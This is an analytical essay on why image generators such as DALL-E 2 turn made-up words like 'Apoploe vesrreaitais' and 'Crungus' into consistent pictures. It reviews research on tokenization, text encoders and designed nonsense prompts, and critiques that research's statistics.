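Ramesh and colleagues had suspected both the CLIP image embedding and the tokens, which hide a word's letters. Liu, Garrette and colleagues tested the effect of the tokens directly in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022). They trained several image generators on the same data for the same number of steps and changed only the text encoder. Some encoders received ordinary tokens, and others received the text byte by byte, so every letter was visible.

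They first tested the encoders without any pictures. They took the language model each encoder came from and trained it to spell words, keeping the encoder fixed. The largest token-based model spelled 66% of the most common English words correctly, compared with 98% for the largest byte-based one. The token-based model did slightly better on moderately common words. A common word is usually a single token, so the input doesn't show its letters, while a rarer word is split into several pieces that also appear in other words.

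The image generators then had to draw signs with one word each, for 500 words ranging from very common to very rare. Access to letters raised accuracy from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. Liu and colleagues trained only the first stage of each generator, which produces pictures 64 pixels wide, as DALL-E 2's first stage does. So low resolution does not prevent a model from spelling one word on a sign, although it may well be a problem for a long line of subtitles.

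Liu and colleagues found that token-based models turned "demonstrated" into "demonstrafied" and sometimes gave irregular verbs a regular ending, as in "fighted" for "fought". In a test with 23 irregular verbs, the regular ending appeared in 11% of the token-based models' pictures and in none of the byte-based models' pictures. They inferred that token-based models partly base a word's spelling on its meaning. This is another way garbled text can carry traces of the subject, and the traces are again pieces of English.

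Tokens can't be the only cause, because other models that used them spelled better than DALL-E 2. A reply to *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* pointed out that OpenAI's first DALL-E could put passable text on teapots and shop fronts, and suggested that the cause might be either the use of CLIP embeddings or a shortage of text in the training pictures. The original post reported that DALL-E 2 reliably spelled one word, "STOP", as long as it was on a stop sign, which is what one would expect if the model needed many written examples of a word before it could draw it. The post also reported that the letters in the model's gibberish came in a more English-like order than random letters would. A fair comparison for DALL-E 2's drawn text would therefore be invented words that look like English, because random letters would share fewer tokens with real words.

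### What better spelling does to the method

The best current generators rarely produce this kind of gibberish in short text. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 gets about 90% of words right on CVTG-2K, a test in which each picture must include two to five separate pieces of text (*Visual Generation in the New Era*, 2026). GPT Image 2 scores 96% on a test of longer English passages, and the HiDream model does slightly better on both tests. OpenAI has since released a newer model, Images 2.6.

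Some models still have difficulty with long and crowded text. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests models on scenes such as menus, receipts and posters, with up to twelve blocks of text, and rates both the text and the scene. The overall English score of Qwen-Image-2512, a recent model, falls from 86.5 at the easiest level to 42.9 at the hardest. Models can also get short text wrong. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) tested a model on quoted strings of 5 to 27 characters. The model drew only 19% of them exactly right before reinforcement learning with a reward for correct text, and 64% afterwards. Older open models do even worse. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion XL often produced unrecognisable characters or unrelated pictures when given 64 words to draw.

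The method that Daras and Dimakis used doesn't work when a model spells well, because there are no made-up words to test. If a picture shows two farmers discussing vegetables in readable English subtitles, one can type the subtitles back in and get vegetables, but this shows only that the model can read and write. Researchers can still collect gibberish from weaker models, or from the small print in crowded pictures, and the method would be easier to run properly there than it was in 2022. With an open model, a researcher could save every string, including the failures, generate hundreds of pictures from each, and look directly at the text encoder's vectors.

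Better spelling does not stop made-up words from working as prompts, because drawing letters and interpreting typed text are different tasks. A model that spells perfectly still has to draw something when a user types "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

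## Do the meanings come from fragments of real words?

The bird phrase produced birds too reliably for luck to explain, so something in it must lead DALL-E 2 towards birds. The leading candidate is a pair of scientific names, since "Apoploe" consists of the first three letters of Apodidae (the swift family), the first three of Ploceidae (the weaver family) and an "e".

### Two bird families in one word

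Several people noticed a likeness to bird names soon after the announcement. Aaron Snoswell, a postdoctoral fellow at Queensland University of Technology, pointed to Apodidae in The Conversation. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports a Twitter user's theory that the gibberish follows subword patterns in the training data. If "apo" and "plo" are both common in the Latin names of birds, a word containing both would produce images of birds. Millière later suggested that the phrase produces birds at least partly because it shares opening tokens with the two family names.

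The DeepLearning.AI article gives "apo", "plo" and "e" as a possible split of "apoploe". For the made-up word to get its meaning from Ploceidae, the "plo" in its middle would have to be the same token as the "plo" at the start of Ploceidae. The two can be the same token because byte-pair encoding usually marks only the ends of words. Daras and Dimakis wondered whether their strings were misspellings of ordinary words in other languages, but found no examples. Such a search could easily miss a string made from pieces of two different names.

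The explanation accounts for only the first word of the phrase, since "vesrreaitais" resembles neither name. If the first word alone determines what the model draws, replacing the second with other nonsense should change the images little.

Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, tested the idea in reverse by building a made-up prompt from real names. In a tweet that ScienceAlert reproduces, Gontijo Lopes described picking two groups of fish from Wikipedia, Actinopterygii and Placodermi, and prompting DALL-E 2 with "placoactin knunfidg", which consistently produced fish. This is better evidence than the resemblance between "Apoploe" and bird names, because Gontijo Lopes chose the subject before seeing any pictures. But it is only one example, with no count of how many images showed fish, and DALL-E 2 may draw animals for a lot of Latin-looking text. A word built the same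 way from two plant families would have been a useful comparison.

The Twitter theory's explanation of the bug phrase is weaker. The phrase produced bugs about half the time, perhaps because its fragments appear with bugs in half of their occurrences in the training data and with other animals in the rest. But the share of pictures need not match the share of captions, since guidance exaggerates whichever association is stronger, and a theory that can be fitted afterwards to any mixture of pictures doesn't explain much. The fish test is more persuasive because its result could have contradicted the theory.

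### One bird in ten, and ten in ten

Daras replied to the critics that the real name "Apodidae" produced a bird in about one picture out of ten, while the "Apoploe" prompt and "Apodidae Ploceidae" each produced birds in ten out of ten.

"Apodidae" did far worse than "Apoploe" at producing birds, but it should have done at least as well if DALL-E 2 had treated "Apoploe" as a misspelling of it. The two family names together did as well as the made-up word, as one would expect if "Apoploe" is a blend and DALL-E 2 needs pieces of both names to produce a bird.

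Ten pictures per prompt are enough to show that the prompts differ. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 45% for the prompt that produced one bird in ten pictures, and 69% or higher for the prompt that produced ten. If both prompts had the same true rate, eleven birds in twenty pictures would split ten and one between them only about once in 8,400 times.

But the counts don't show why the prompts differ. "Ploceidae" alone might also give ten birds out of ten. In that case "Apodidae" added nothing to the pair, and "Apoploe" could still be a damaged version of "Ploceidae". Or any two animal families in a row might make DALL-E 2 more likely to draw an animal, and the bird families might make that animal a bird.

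"Apodidae" is also a problem for the fragment explanation. It starts with "apo" and has the ending that all animal family names share, but it hardly ever produced a bird. So "apo" can't be a strong sign of birds. Either "plo" accounts for most of the effect, or the two pieces together have an effect that neither has alone. A few more batches would help distinguish these possibilities, starting with "Ploceidae" alone and "Apodidae" paired with the name of a beetle family.

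### How a text encoder combines the pieces

It would not be unusual for the pieces of a made-up word to have a joint effect, because text encoders treat ordinary words this way. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) developed a way to see what each token contributes. They ran a whole prompt through the text encoder, kept one token's vector, replaced the others with vectors from an empty prompt, and generated a picture from the result. In their main example, the tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican.

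Nothing about the letters "lic" suggests a bird. The encoder had combined the three pieces and stored the result mostly in one of them. In 89% of nearly 3,900 words and phrases, at least one token could produce the whole item alone. In items of two or more tokens, about half the tokens could not do this, and removing them rarely harmed the picture. A token's resemblance to the full word only moderately predicted whether it carried the meaning.

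Kaplan and colleagues left out prompts with misspellings and rare words, so they did not test anything like "apoploe". But their results make it risky to infer a made-up word's effect from what its pieces mean elsewhere. They mainly report results for FLUX-schnell, an open model whose encoder processes text in both directions.

In CLIP's encoder, by contrast, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. So if "Apoploe" and "Apodidae" begin with the same token, they have the same first vector, as does every other word that begins with that token, including words unrelated to birds. If one of these words produces birds in one image out of ten and another in all ten, the difference has to come from the later tokens.

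Kaplan and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates most of the meaning in a single summary token at the end and leaves the other tokens weak. Stable Diffusion fills every prompt up to 77 positions with copies of an end marker. "A man riding a bicycle" has five word tokens and 71 end markers, and information from the words flows into all of them, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion generated similar pictures from one end marker and from the full set. The separate pieces of a made-up word reach the image generator, but vectors that represent the whole prompt heavily outnumber them.

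In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers. Early layers often acted as a "bag of concepts", with the right objects but the wrong relations between them. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared early, while less common ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared only in later layers. In Deep Floyd, a model whose encoder comes from a language model, an uncommon animal appeared first as a generic animal, then as the right broad kind, such as a bird or a mammal, and finally as the right species.

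Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder did not show the same progression from a general category to a specific animal. Its first meaningful picture usually resembled the final animal already, and later layers refined it. This does not support the idea that a made-up word gets as far as "bird" and then stops. The method of Toker and colleagues could still help test whether the pieces of "apoploe" start with subjects of their own, since these might show up in the early layers before the bird does.

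### Deleted letters and added words

Snoswell thought tokens could be an important factor but not a complete explanation, partly because deleting single characters seemed to cause specific kinds of damage. The Conversation gives no examples.

This is weaker evidence against fragments than it may seem, because a fragment explanation also predicts that different deletions do different damage. In the toy tokenizer described earlier, "finowl" splits into "fin" + "owl". Deleting the "i" gives "f" + "n" + "owl", which loses the fish part and keeps the owl. Deleting the "w" gives "fin" + "o" + "l", so only the fish part survives. If tokens matter, the damage to a real phrase should depend on which tokens the deletion breaks. Checking this would require recording the tokens along with the pictures.

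Looking like a real word to a human reader is clearly not enough to give a made-up word that meaning. According to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language*, Hilton thought "Evve waeles", from the picture of whales, was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Yet as a prompt it did not produce whales. AI Weirdness asked for a robot saying something profound about language and got the words "Leotunqualon" and "Loclaque", which share several letters with "language". As prompts, they produced invertebrates and food. These failures are compatible with the fragment explanation, since words that share letters may not share tokens, but they show how little a reader can predict from a word's spelling.

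Exact tokens don't seem to be essential either. In *51 Ways to Spell the Image Giraffe*, a talk at the hacker congress 39C3, Liu and Kühr counted 51 ways to build "giraffe" from the tokens in a model's vocabulary. A tokenizer normally produces only one of these. They bypassed it and fed other combinations directly to image models, and splits such as "g" + "iraffe" and "gir" + "affe" still gave recognisable results. They concluded that the beginnings and ends of tokens are particularly important. An encoder can apparently recognise a word from pieces that rarely occur together, which makes it more plausible that it also responds to loosely combined pieces of bird names.

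The effect of surrounding words is a more serious problem for the idea that the meanings come only from word fragments. When Hilton added a request for a 3D render to the prompt, the bird phrase produced images of bugs, even though its fragments were unchanged.

Surrounding words can also override the meaning of a real word. Kaplan and colleagues examined nearly 16,000 pairs of items that occurred in the same prompt, and in 11% of them one item's vectors had picked up visible information about the other. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. They also assembled 110 prompts in which a model had misread an unambiguous word, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", which gave baseball bats. In 93% of these cases the word's vectors already had the wrong meaning when they left the encoder, so the error usually arose there. This figure doesn't measure how often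 misreadings happen, because the prompts were chosen for failing. If context can override the meaning of a word as familiar as "bats", it should be easier to override that of "Apoploe".

One test is to add "3d render" before or after the phrase and see whether the birds disappear. In CLIP, adding it after the phrase changes only the vectors that come later, while adding it before also changes the vectors for the phrase's own tokens. If the birds disappear either way, the end markers are probably responsible.

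### Between two meanings

The fragment explanation works only if pieces of two names can combine into one recognisable subject. Matsuhira and colleagues made the best measurements of something similar. When they mixed two nouns' vectors in equal parts, Stable Diffusion usually drew both subjects.

They also tried unequal mixtures, which are probably more realistic for a made-up word, since there is no reason for its vector to land exactly halfway. They counted a subject as present if at least two of ten pictures showed it:

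| Share of the weaker noun in the mixture | Weaker noun present | Both nouns together in at least two pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 14% |
| 20% | 31% | 30% |
| 30% | 41% | 35% |
| 40% | 71% | 52% |

The stronger noun was present in 99% to 100% of these cases, so a vector can be well away from a familiar word and still produce that word's subject nearly every time. In some of the pictures that combined two subjects, both appeared in one scene, like a calf in a cave, and in others one subject had the other's texture, like a spider in armour.

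If the vector for "Apoploe" lies between those for swifts and weavers, it should produce a bird whichever family has the stronger influence. That would explain why the phrase is so reliable when used alone. A string whose pieces come from unrelated words would be less stable, which fits the bug phrase better than the idea about shares of captions does. The species in the pictures could help test this explanation. Swifts have long, narrow wings, and weavers are small, finch-like birds, often yellow, that build hanging nests. If the pictures show neither, the two families may not be the source.

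But Matsuhira and colleagues calculated their mixed vectors directly from vectors for phrases like "a photo of a calf", not from made-up words. The phrases used common nouns that are easy to picture. The mixing didn't involve a tokenizer, and the experiment doesn't show that joining pieces of two names produces a vector between the vectors for those names. In a second part of the work, they did generate pictures for nonwords such as "calve", which sounds like both "calf" and "cave". They used an additional encoder trained to place a nonword among words that sound similar, so the mixing happened by design.

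A real word with two meanings is a closer comparison because it goes through the ordinary encoder. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) reports that diffusion models sometimes draw both meanings of such a word. Stable Diffusion results are a reasonable guide to DALL-E 2 here because both models use CLIP, though their encoders and image generators differ.

### Measuring the distance to "bird"

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the vector for the bird phrase lies near "bird". If it does, shared fragments could be the cause, or it could be an accident, as Bach's view of random strings would suggest.

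Anyone with an open CLIP model could measure the distance in an afternoon by computing the phrase's similarity to a thousand common nouns and seeing where "bird" ranks, then repeating this for several hundred nonsense strings of similar length. The conjecture passes if "bird" ranks near the top for the phrase but rarely for the others. The ranking matters more than the raw similarity, because even a true match can have a low similarity. When Matsuhira and colleagues compared generated pictures with correct and incorrect descriptions, the cosine similarity that best separated the two was only 0.15, out of a maximum of 1.

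Comparing the phrase with photographs of birds and other subjects would be an even better test, because CLIP was trained to match texts with images, not to compare texts directly with each other. A positive result would support the conjecture only for the CLIP model tested. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because DALL-E 2's own encoder might behave differently.

Closeness to "bird" would not reveal whether the fragments caused it. For that, one has to change the phrase a piece at a time and count the birds:

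| Change | If pieces of bird names matter | If the string is near "bird" by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "vesrreaitais" with other nonsense | Birds mostly remain | Birds often disappear |
| Replace the piece shared with Ploceidae | Birds mostly disappear | No worse than replacing any other piece |
| Put the Ploceidae piece first | Birds mostly remain | Birds often disappear |
| Build new words from the openings of other bird families | More birds than from similar nonsense | No more birds than from similar nonsense |

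Changing part of a word can make the tokenizer split the whole word differently, so a careful test would feed in the tokens directly, as Liu and Kühr did. It would also include similarly Latin-looking words that contain no pieces of bird names. A word's general form may matter too. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) got more consistent pictures from invented words with familiar English sound clusters than from random ones.

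Kaplan and colleagues' methods could help explain the failures with added styles. They corrected many misread words by encoding each word without the misleading context, then putting the resulting vectors back into the full prompt. In FLUX-schnell, this cut misreadings from 94% of the selected prompts to 14%. The same repair would test the bird phrase in any open model where the phrase produces birds. If adding "3d render" removes the birds and the repair brings them back, the added words had changed the phrase's meaning inside the text encoder. If the repair doesn't bring them back, the problem lies in how the image generator uses the vectors.

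## Can made-up words be designed to produce a chosen picture?

If pieces of real words keep their associations, people should be able to build a made-up word for a subject they choose. Gontijo Lopes had done this once, with fish. In August 2022 Millière, a researcher at Columbia University, tried it on DALL-E 2 with ten subjects, joining pieces of the words for each subject in several languages. Millière called this macaronic prompting. A second method, evocative prompting, uses made-up words that look like a certain kind of real word, such as a Latin species name.

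### Joining pieces from several languages

"Macaronic" is an old term for text that mixes languages. Bilingual speakers sometimes mix languages within a single word, as when people in Pakistan add Urdu suffixes to English nouns. An image model can learn words from several languages even if its makers didn't plan it, because captions collected from the internet are not all in English.

For birds, Millière joined pieces of the German word Vögel, the Italian uccelli, the French oiseaux and the Spanish pájaros to make "uccoisegeljaros" (ucc + oise + gel + jaros), and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Here are some of the other words:

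| Subject | Made-up word | Words it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | insekafetti | insetti, Käfer |
| Butterfly | farpapmaripterling | farfalla, papillon, mariposa, Schmetterling |
| Rabbit | coniglapkaninc | coniglio, lapin, Kaninchen |
| Plane | avflugzereo | avion, Flugzeug, aereo |
| Firefighter | feuerpompbomber | Feuerwehrmann, pompier, bombero |

The made-up word for a firefighter ends in "bomber", which means something quite different in English. Millière still lists it among the effective words, so its other parts apparently influenced the images more than the English meaning did.

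Millière made "uccoisegeljaros" from CLIP's tokens for the four bird words, but found that cutting the words at arbitrary points worked just as well. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" also produced birds. This is not so surprising, because the tokenizer applies its merges to the finished string, regardless of where a person joined the pieces, and a merge can cross a join. In the toy tokenizer described earlier, joining "zo" and "wl" gives the tokens "z" and "owl".

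Cutting words carefully doesn't guarantee that their original tokens survive. The "gel" in Vögel has an end-of-word mark, so it is a different token from the "gel" inside "uccoisegeljaros". The encoder must therefore be able to link a string to birds without receiving the exact tokens of any bird word. Liu and Kühr's unusual ways of splitting "giraffe" also suggest this.

Using several languages may also make the word more robust, because if one piece loses its link to the subject, another may keep it. As an invented example, suppose each of four pieces independently has a 40% chance of keeping its link to birds, and one link is enough. The word then works with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Pieces that lose their link do little harm as long as they don't suggest another subject.

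But it isn't clear that all the pieces are needed. All three bird words contain "ois" from the French word and "jar" from the Spanish one, and either might be enough. Replacing one piece at a time with nonsense of the same length would test this. It would also help to know how reliably "uccelli" or "pájaros" produces birds on its own, since "Apodidae", a real name for a bird family, produced them in only one of ten pictures.

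Even so, macaronic words support the fragment explanation better than the bird phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" does, because Millière chose their subjects beforehand. They show that fragments can be enough to produce a subject, but not that fragments are responsible for that phrase's birds. The phrase's supposed sources contribute only three letters each, while "Uccoisegeljaros" contains five of the seven letters of pájaros in a row.

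### Macaronic words in English sentences

Millière also put these words into English sentences, "with some success". The four examples describe an exasperated man, a butterfly landing on a firefighter, a creature that is part lizard and part butterfly, and a lizard eating a butterfly.

The best test is the prompt "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber", because a butterfly landing on a firefighter is so unusual that drawing one is unlikely to lead the model to add the other. The lizard eating a butterfly is a weaker test, as are Daras and Dimakis's birds eating bugs, because the word "eating" alone could account for the insect.

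The picture of the exasperated man is hard to judge for a different reason. The prompt was "A man in a state of exaspenttausacion", and one of the source words, the German Enttäuschung, means disappointment, so almost any picture of an unhappy man would fit.

Both lizard prompts end with "digital art", so they also test whether the words keep their meanings when the user asks for a style. The bird phrase lost its meaning when Hilton asked for a 3D render. But one style is too few to show that macaronic words keep their meanings more reliably. Millière also gives no success rates for the sentences and does not compare them with the same sentences in plain English. That comparison would be needed to interpret any failures, because DALL-E 2 often failed at unusual scenes described in ordinary words.

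Combining parts of words from a single language also works. Millière combined "creepy" and "spooky" into "creepooky", "happy" and "cheerful" into "happeerful", and "loving" and "compassionate" into "lovssionate", and used them in prompts like "A very creepooky person". The made-up word only has to convey a quality here, because "person" already names the subject. A human reader could probably guess what all three words mean.

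### Words that only look right

Millière defines an evocative word as one that need not contain any part of an existing word in any language. It works because its letter combinations are common in a particular kind of word. DALL-E 2 generated pictures of organisms from the mock species names "ceralineus rabaventis", "rygamera pultris" and "bogirus bogirae". Millière found the method easy to apply to medicines as well, with names like "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen".

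These words select only a category, whereas a macaronic word is supposed to produce a particular subject. "Organism" is also a very easy category to hit. Even real scientific names may do little more than select a broad category. A member of the naturalists' site iNaturalist reported, in the forum thread *Coming soon*, that entering the same scientific name could produce anything from insects to mammals. That is only one person's experience, but it is consistent with the result for "Apodidae", where only one of ten pictures showed a bird.

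Mock place names give more specific results. In DALL-E 2, "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like a German or Austrian village, "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town, and "Beaussoncour" a historic French one. These differences suggest that the model does not simply draw a generic pretty village for any unknown name.

A much larger experiment supports the idea that the look of a language affects pictures. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, asked seven image models for pictures of people from 171 cultural identities, using prompts such as "A photo of a German person" in 14 languages. In six of the seven models, the pictures were on average closer to the average picture for the prompt's language than to the average picture for the identity. Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish prompts, though the prompts asked only for people.

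The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model whose images mostly reflected the prompt's meaning. But for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers hadn't explicitly trained it on, the images reflected the language more than the meaning. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that a text encoder relies on surface cues when it has had too little exposure to a language. For such an encoder, a Finnish sentence isn't very different from a made-up phrase that looks Finnish. But the prompts contained real words, so the result is only indirect evidence about names like "Woldenbüchel".

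### Adding English roots to a Latin frame

Millière's most informative examples combine the two methods. They put pieces of English words in front of the Latin-looking endings "-osus" and "-ensis":

| Prompt | English roots | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|---|
| watosus swimensis | water, swimming | Aquatic animals |
| flyosus wingensis | flying, winged | Flying insects |
| cutiosus adorablensis | cute, adorable | Cute mammals |
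| scariosus ferocianensis | scary, ferocious | Creepy-crawlies such as scorpions |

The endings are the same in all four prompts, so the English roots must explain why the animals differ. But "water" and "swimming" could just as well have produced a swimming pool with people in it, so the endings are probably why the model drew animals at all. One could test this by keeping the roots and replacing the endings with letters that don't look Latin.

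The roots of "flyosus wingensis" suggest flight without naming an animal. DALL-E 2 drew insects, although birds would have fitted equally well. A string can therefore mean "something that flies", which is the meaning Daras and Dimakis proposed for their bird phrase, and still produce only one kind of flying animal.

### Pieces or overall resemblance?

Millière distinguishes the methods by whether they rely on local or global features of a prompt. A macaronic word relies on local features, the chunks of real words in it, while an evocative word relies on its overall similarity to words of a certain type.

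The examples don't divide this neatly. "Beaussoncour" contains the French words "beau" and "cour", and many Italian place names begin with "Val". Millière also noticed that one word can work in either way. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced birds in DALL-E 2, but in the smaller DALL-E mini it produced French-looking houses, so there it worked only by looking French.

The same explanation may cover both methods. The encoder processes a Latin ending in the same way as a fragment of "pájaros", but the ending comes from thousands of species names instead of one word, so it would be associated with living things in general. If that is right, the pieces of an evocative word have broader associations than those of a macaronic word.

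Rearranging the pieces of a made-up name would help test whether the pieces or the overall form matter more. "Ensisswim osuswat" has the same roots and endings as "watosus swimensis" but no longer looks like a species name. If it still produced aquatic animals, that would suggest the pieces matter more. Rearranging them would also change the tokens, so the test would need several such words.

A small change to a made-up word's ending can apparently change the whole subject of the picture. In *Emergent Text-to-Image Generation Using Short Neologism Prompts and Negative Prompts*, Kanada (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the made-up word "Mondalian" and got European-looking towns by the water, while "Mondalium" produced plants. Kanada suggested that the ending of "Mondalium" recalls botanical names like Trifolium, but proposed this explanation after seeing the pictures. Trying the same ending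 on a dozen other made-up words would test the explanation more fairly.

### Selection and missing controls

Millière says the sample pictures for the main macaronic words are not cherry-picked, but the words themselves may have been. Millière could have tried several hybrids for each subject and kept the best, and the paper doesn't include a count of failures. It does include a second butterfly word, "maripofarterling", so Millière tried at least one alternative.

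Luck is still a poor explanation. Besides the bird words, the paper shows pictures for eight macaronic words used alone, each with a different subject. Suppose an arbitrary nonsense word has a 5% chance of producing mainly pictures of a given subject. If Millière had made only one word per subject, the chance that all eight would work would be about 4 in 100 billion. Even with 20 words per subject, or 160 in all, the chance of finding a working word for every subject would be only about 3%.

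Selection matters more when estimating how often the method works. Millière's results are compatible with half of all macaronic words succeeding, or only one in ten. At the higher rate, anyone who knows a few languages can make a working word in a minute, while at the lower rate the method is closer to searching for lucky strings.

Each of the three bird words also has only four pictures. If all four show birds, the 95% interval for how often the word produces a bird runs from about 40% to 100%, so the word could be nearly as dependable as "bird" or could fail more than half the time.

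Millière also did not compare the designed words with random strings of similar length, or the mock species names with invented words that don't look Latin. Fraser later ran a comparison of this kind, with English sound clusters. Such controls matter especially for birds. When Kanada generated 36 pictures from random letters and hyphens with Stable Diffusion 1.5, nine (25%) looked like photographs of birds and five included humans. With so few pictures, the true share of birds could be from about 12% to 42%, and DALL-E 2 may behave differently. Kanada guesses that prompts with only weak associations tend to produce birds. If so, birds are one of the worst subjects for testing made-up words.

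If a quarter of all nonsense strings mainly produced birds, three arbitrary strings would all produce birds about 1 time in 64, compared with 1 time in 8,000 if the share were 5%. The birds from "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would also be much less remarkable. Millière's rabbits, cliffs and firefighters are therefore better evidence for the method than the birds are.

### Later tests with counts

Kanada also tested how much of a real name has to survive, by changing the name of the painter Mondrian in prompts to Stable Diffusion XL:

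| Prompt | Change | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| mondriian | Extra "i" | None of 12 unrelated to Mondrian's patterns |
| mondriean | Extra "e" | 1 of 12 unrelated |
| drian | First three letters removed | 9 of 12 considerably different |
| mondri | Last two letters removed | Grids and tiles, no count |
| mondr | Last three letters removed | None related |
| mandrian | "o" changed to "a" | Like statues or emblems, no count |

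Changing one letter near the start weakened the resemblance more than removing two at the end. This would be expected if the effect depends on which tokens are broken, though Kanada did not record the tokens. The failure of "mondr", which keeps five of the name's eight letters, also shows that a single large fragment isn't always enough, which makes it more plausible that macaronic words benefit from having several. However, Kanada judged the resemblance by eye, and abstract patterns are more open to interpretation than pictures of rabbits.

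The largest controlled test of designed words measured a simpler effect, the association of sounds with shapes. Most people match the made-up word "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion has a similar tendency. They built 324 words from letters with "sharp" sounds, such as "kitaki", and 324 from letters with "round" sounds, such as "bodubo". They put each word into a prompt such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object" and used CLIP to score how sharp or round the pictures looked.

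When a sharp word and a round word were chosen at random, the sharp word had the sharper-looking pictures 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This design avoids most of the problems above, because a rule generated the words and each group served as a control for the other. But the effect of spelling alone can be weak. Alper and Averbuch-Elor asked 75 people to match pictures with such words, and the participants were right 55% of the time. Another 100 people were right 73% of the time for pictures made with "kiki" and "bouba".

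Some of the words produced recognisable objects instead of abstract shapes, apparently because they resembled English words. Fragments of English words might therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of sound. A later study, *What does Kiki look like?* (2024), partly contradicts the finding. Its results for CLIP varied with the method of testing and analysis, and it found no such effect in two other models that process images and text, BLIP2 and ViLT.

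## Do nonsense words with no obvious source produce consistent pictures?

In June 2022 the comedian Guy Kelly typed "Crungus" into DALL-E mini, and the model drew a monstrous, hairy humanoid. Further attempts produced much the same creature. Macaronic words are built from known parts, but nobody could explain why "Crungus" produced a monster. Kelly posted about it on Twitter, and people replied with their own experiments, using variants of the word and other image generators.

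According to Analytics Insight, Kelly found "Crungus" while looking for made-up words that a model could somehow turn into a clear image. So the word was picked because it worked, and there is no record of the words that failed. If the public version of DALL-E mini used CLIP to choose which pictures to show, this would also have made them look more alike than the model's unfiltered pictures.

Kelly thought the most likely cause was a software error. This doesn't explain much, because there is no correct picture of a Crungus for the model to get wrong. Another suggested source was the Krampus, a horned figure from Alpine folklore with a similar name, whose masks look a lot like the Crungus. People soon dropped that idea because "Krampus" produced different pictures. That may have been premature, because a real name and a made-up word that resembles it can produce quite different results. In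 DALL-E 2, "Apodidae" produced birds far less often than "Apoploe" did. The Krampus remains a possible source, but the resemblance is the only evidence for it.

Kelly also pointed to the ending "-rungus", which recalls Oderus Urungus, a heavy metal performer of similar appearance, and wondered whether the model treated the word as a name for some kind of orc. Fraser later proposed that several pieces combine: the "cr-" of "crash" and "crush", the "-ung-" of "fungus" and "dungeon", and the "-us" of Latin species names, which may also explain why mock Latin names produced animals in DALL-E 2. These pieces could suggest something unpleasant and alive, but none of them suggests hair.

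No one backed these explanations with counts. A simple test would change one part of the word at a time, as in "Brungus", "Cringus" and "Crungle", and count how many images still show the monster. The test would need the 2022 model, because later versions, under the name Craiyon, reportedly no longer produce the creature.

Loab, another famous monster, began with garbled text in a picture. In April 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson asked an image model for the opposite of Marlon Brando and got a logo with the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then asked for the opposite of that logo, and the model repeatedly produced the same devastated-looking woman. These pictures depended on negative prompt weights, which push the model away from a text, so they don't show that the lettering meant anything as an ordinary prompt.

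### Two hundred invented words

Fraser modeled more nonsense words on "Crungus". The method relies on phonesthemes, sound clusters that recur in words of related meaning. Many English words starting with gl- relate to light ("glow", "gleam", "glitter"), and many starting with sn- relate to the nose or mouth ("snout", "sniff", "sneeze"). Fraser combined ten openings such as cr- and sn-, ten middles such as -ung- and -udge-, and eight endings such as -oid and -us. The experiment used 200 of the 800 possible combinations, all five to nine letters long and none in an English dictionary.

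The three comparison groups were 100 pronounceable random strings, 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants, and four known words ("goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus", although the last is itself made up). Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 pictures for each of the 354 words, 5,664 in total, using the prompt "a" plus the word and the same 16 seeds each time.

To measure consistency, Fraser computed a CLIP embedding for every picture and found the most similar other picture in the whole pool. Purity@1 is the share of a word's 16 pictures whose most similar picture came from the same word. If this is true of 5 of the 16, the score is 5/16, or 0.3125.

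| Group | Examples | Words | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Words scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from phonesthemes | snudgeoid, crashax | 200 | 0.371 | 0.3125 | 7 |
| Random, pronounceable | diwoz, ramum | 100 | 0.209 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Consonant strings | nkblq, rjrv | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known words | goblin, mushroom | 4 | 0.672 | 0.6875 | 1 |

The phonestheme words scored 0.16 higher on average than the random pronounceable strings, a moderate difference of 0.55 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores are normally distributed, a phonestheme word picked at random would outscore a random string only about 65% of the time. If the groups were the same and the words were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

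Fraser found no significant difference between the pronounceable strings and the consonant strings (p = 0.158), and concluded that pronounceability alone does not produce coherent pictures. The data can't support such a firm conclusion, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.16. Pronounceability might have no effect, or its effect might be as large as the one phonesthemes appear to have.

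The main comparison also doesn't control for word length. Fraser describes the sound clusters as the only systematic difference between the phonestheme words and the random pronounceable strings. But the random strings followed patterns, such as consonant-vowel-consonant, that allow at most five letters, while the phonestheme words had up to nine. A longer word will often have more tokens, and so more chances to include one that suggests a subject.

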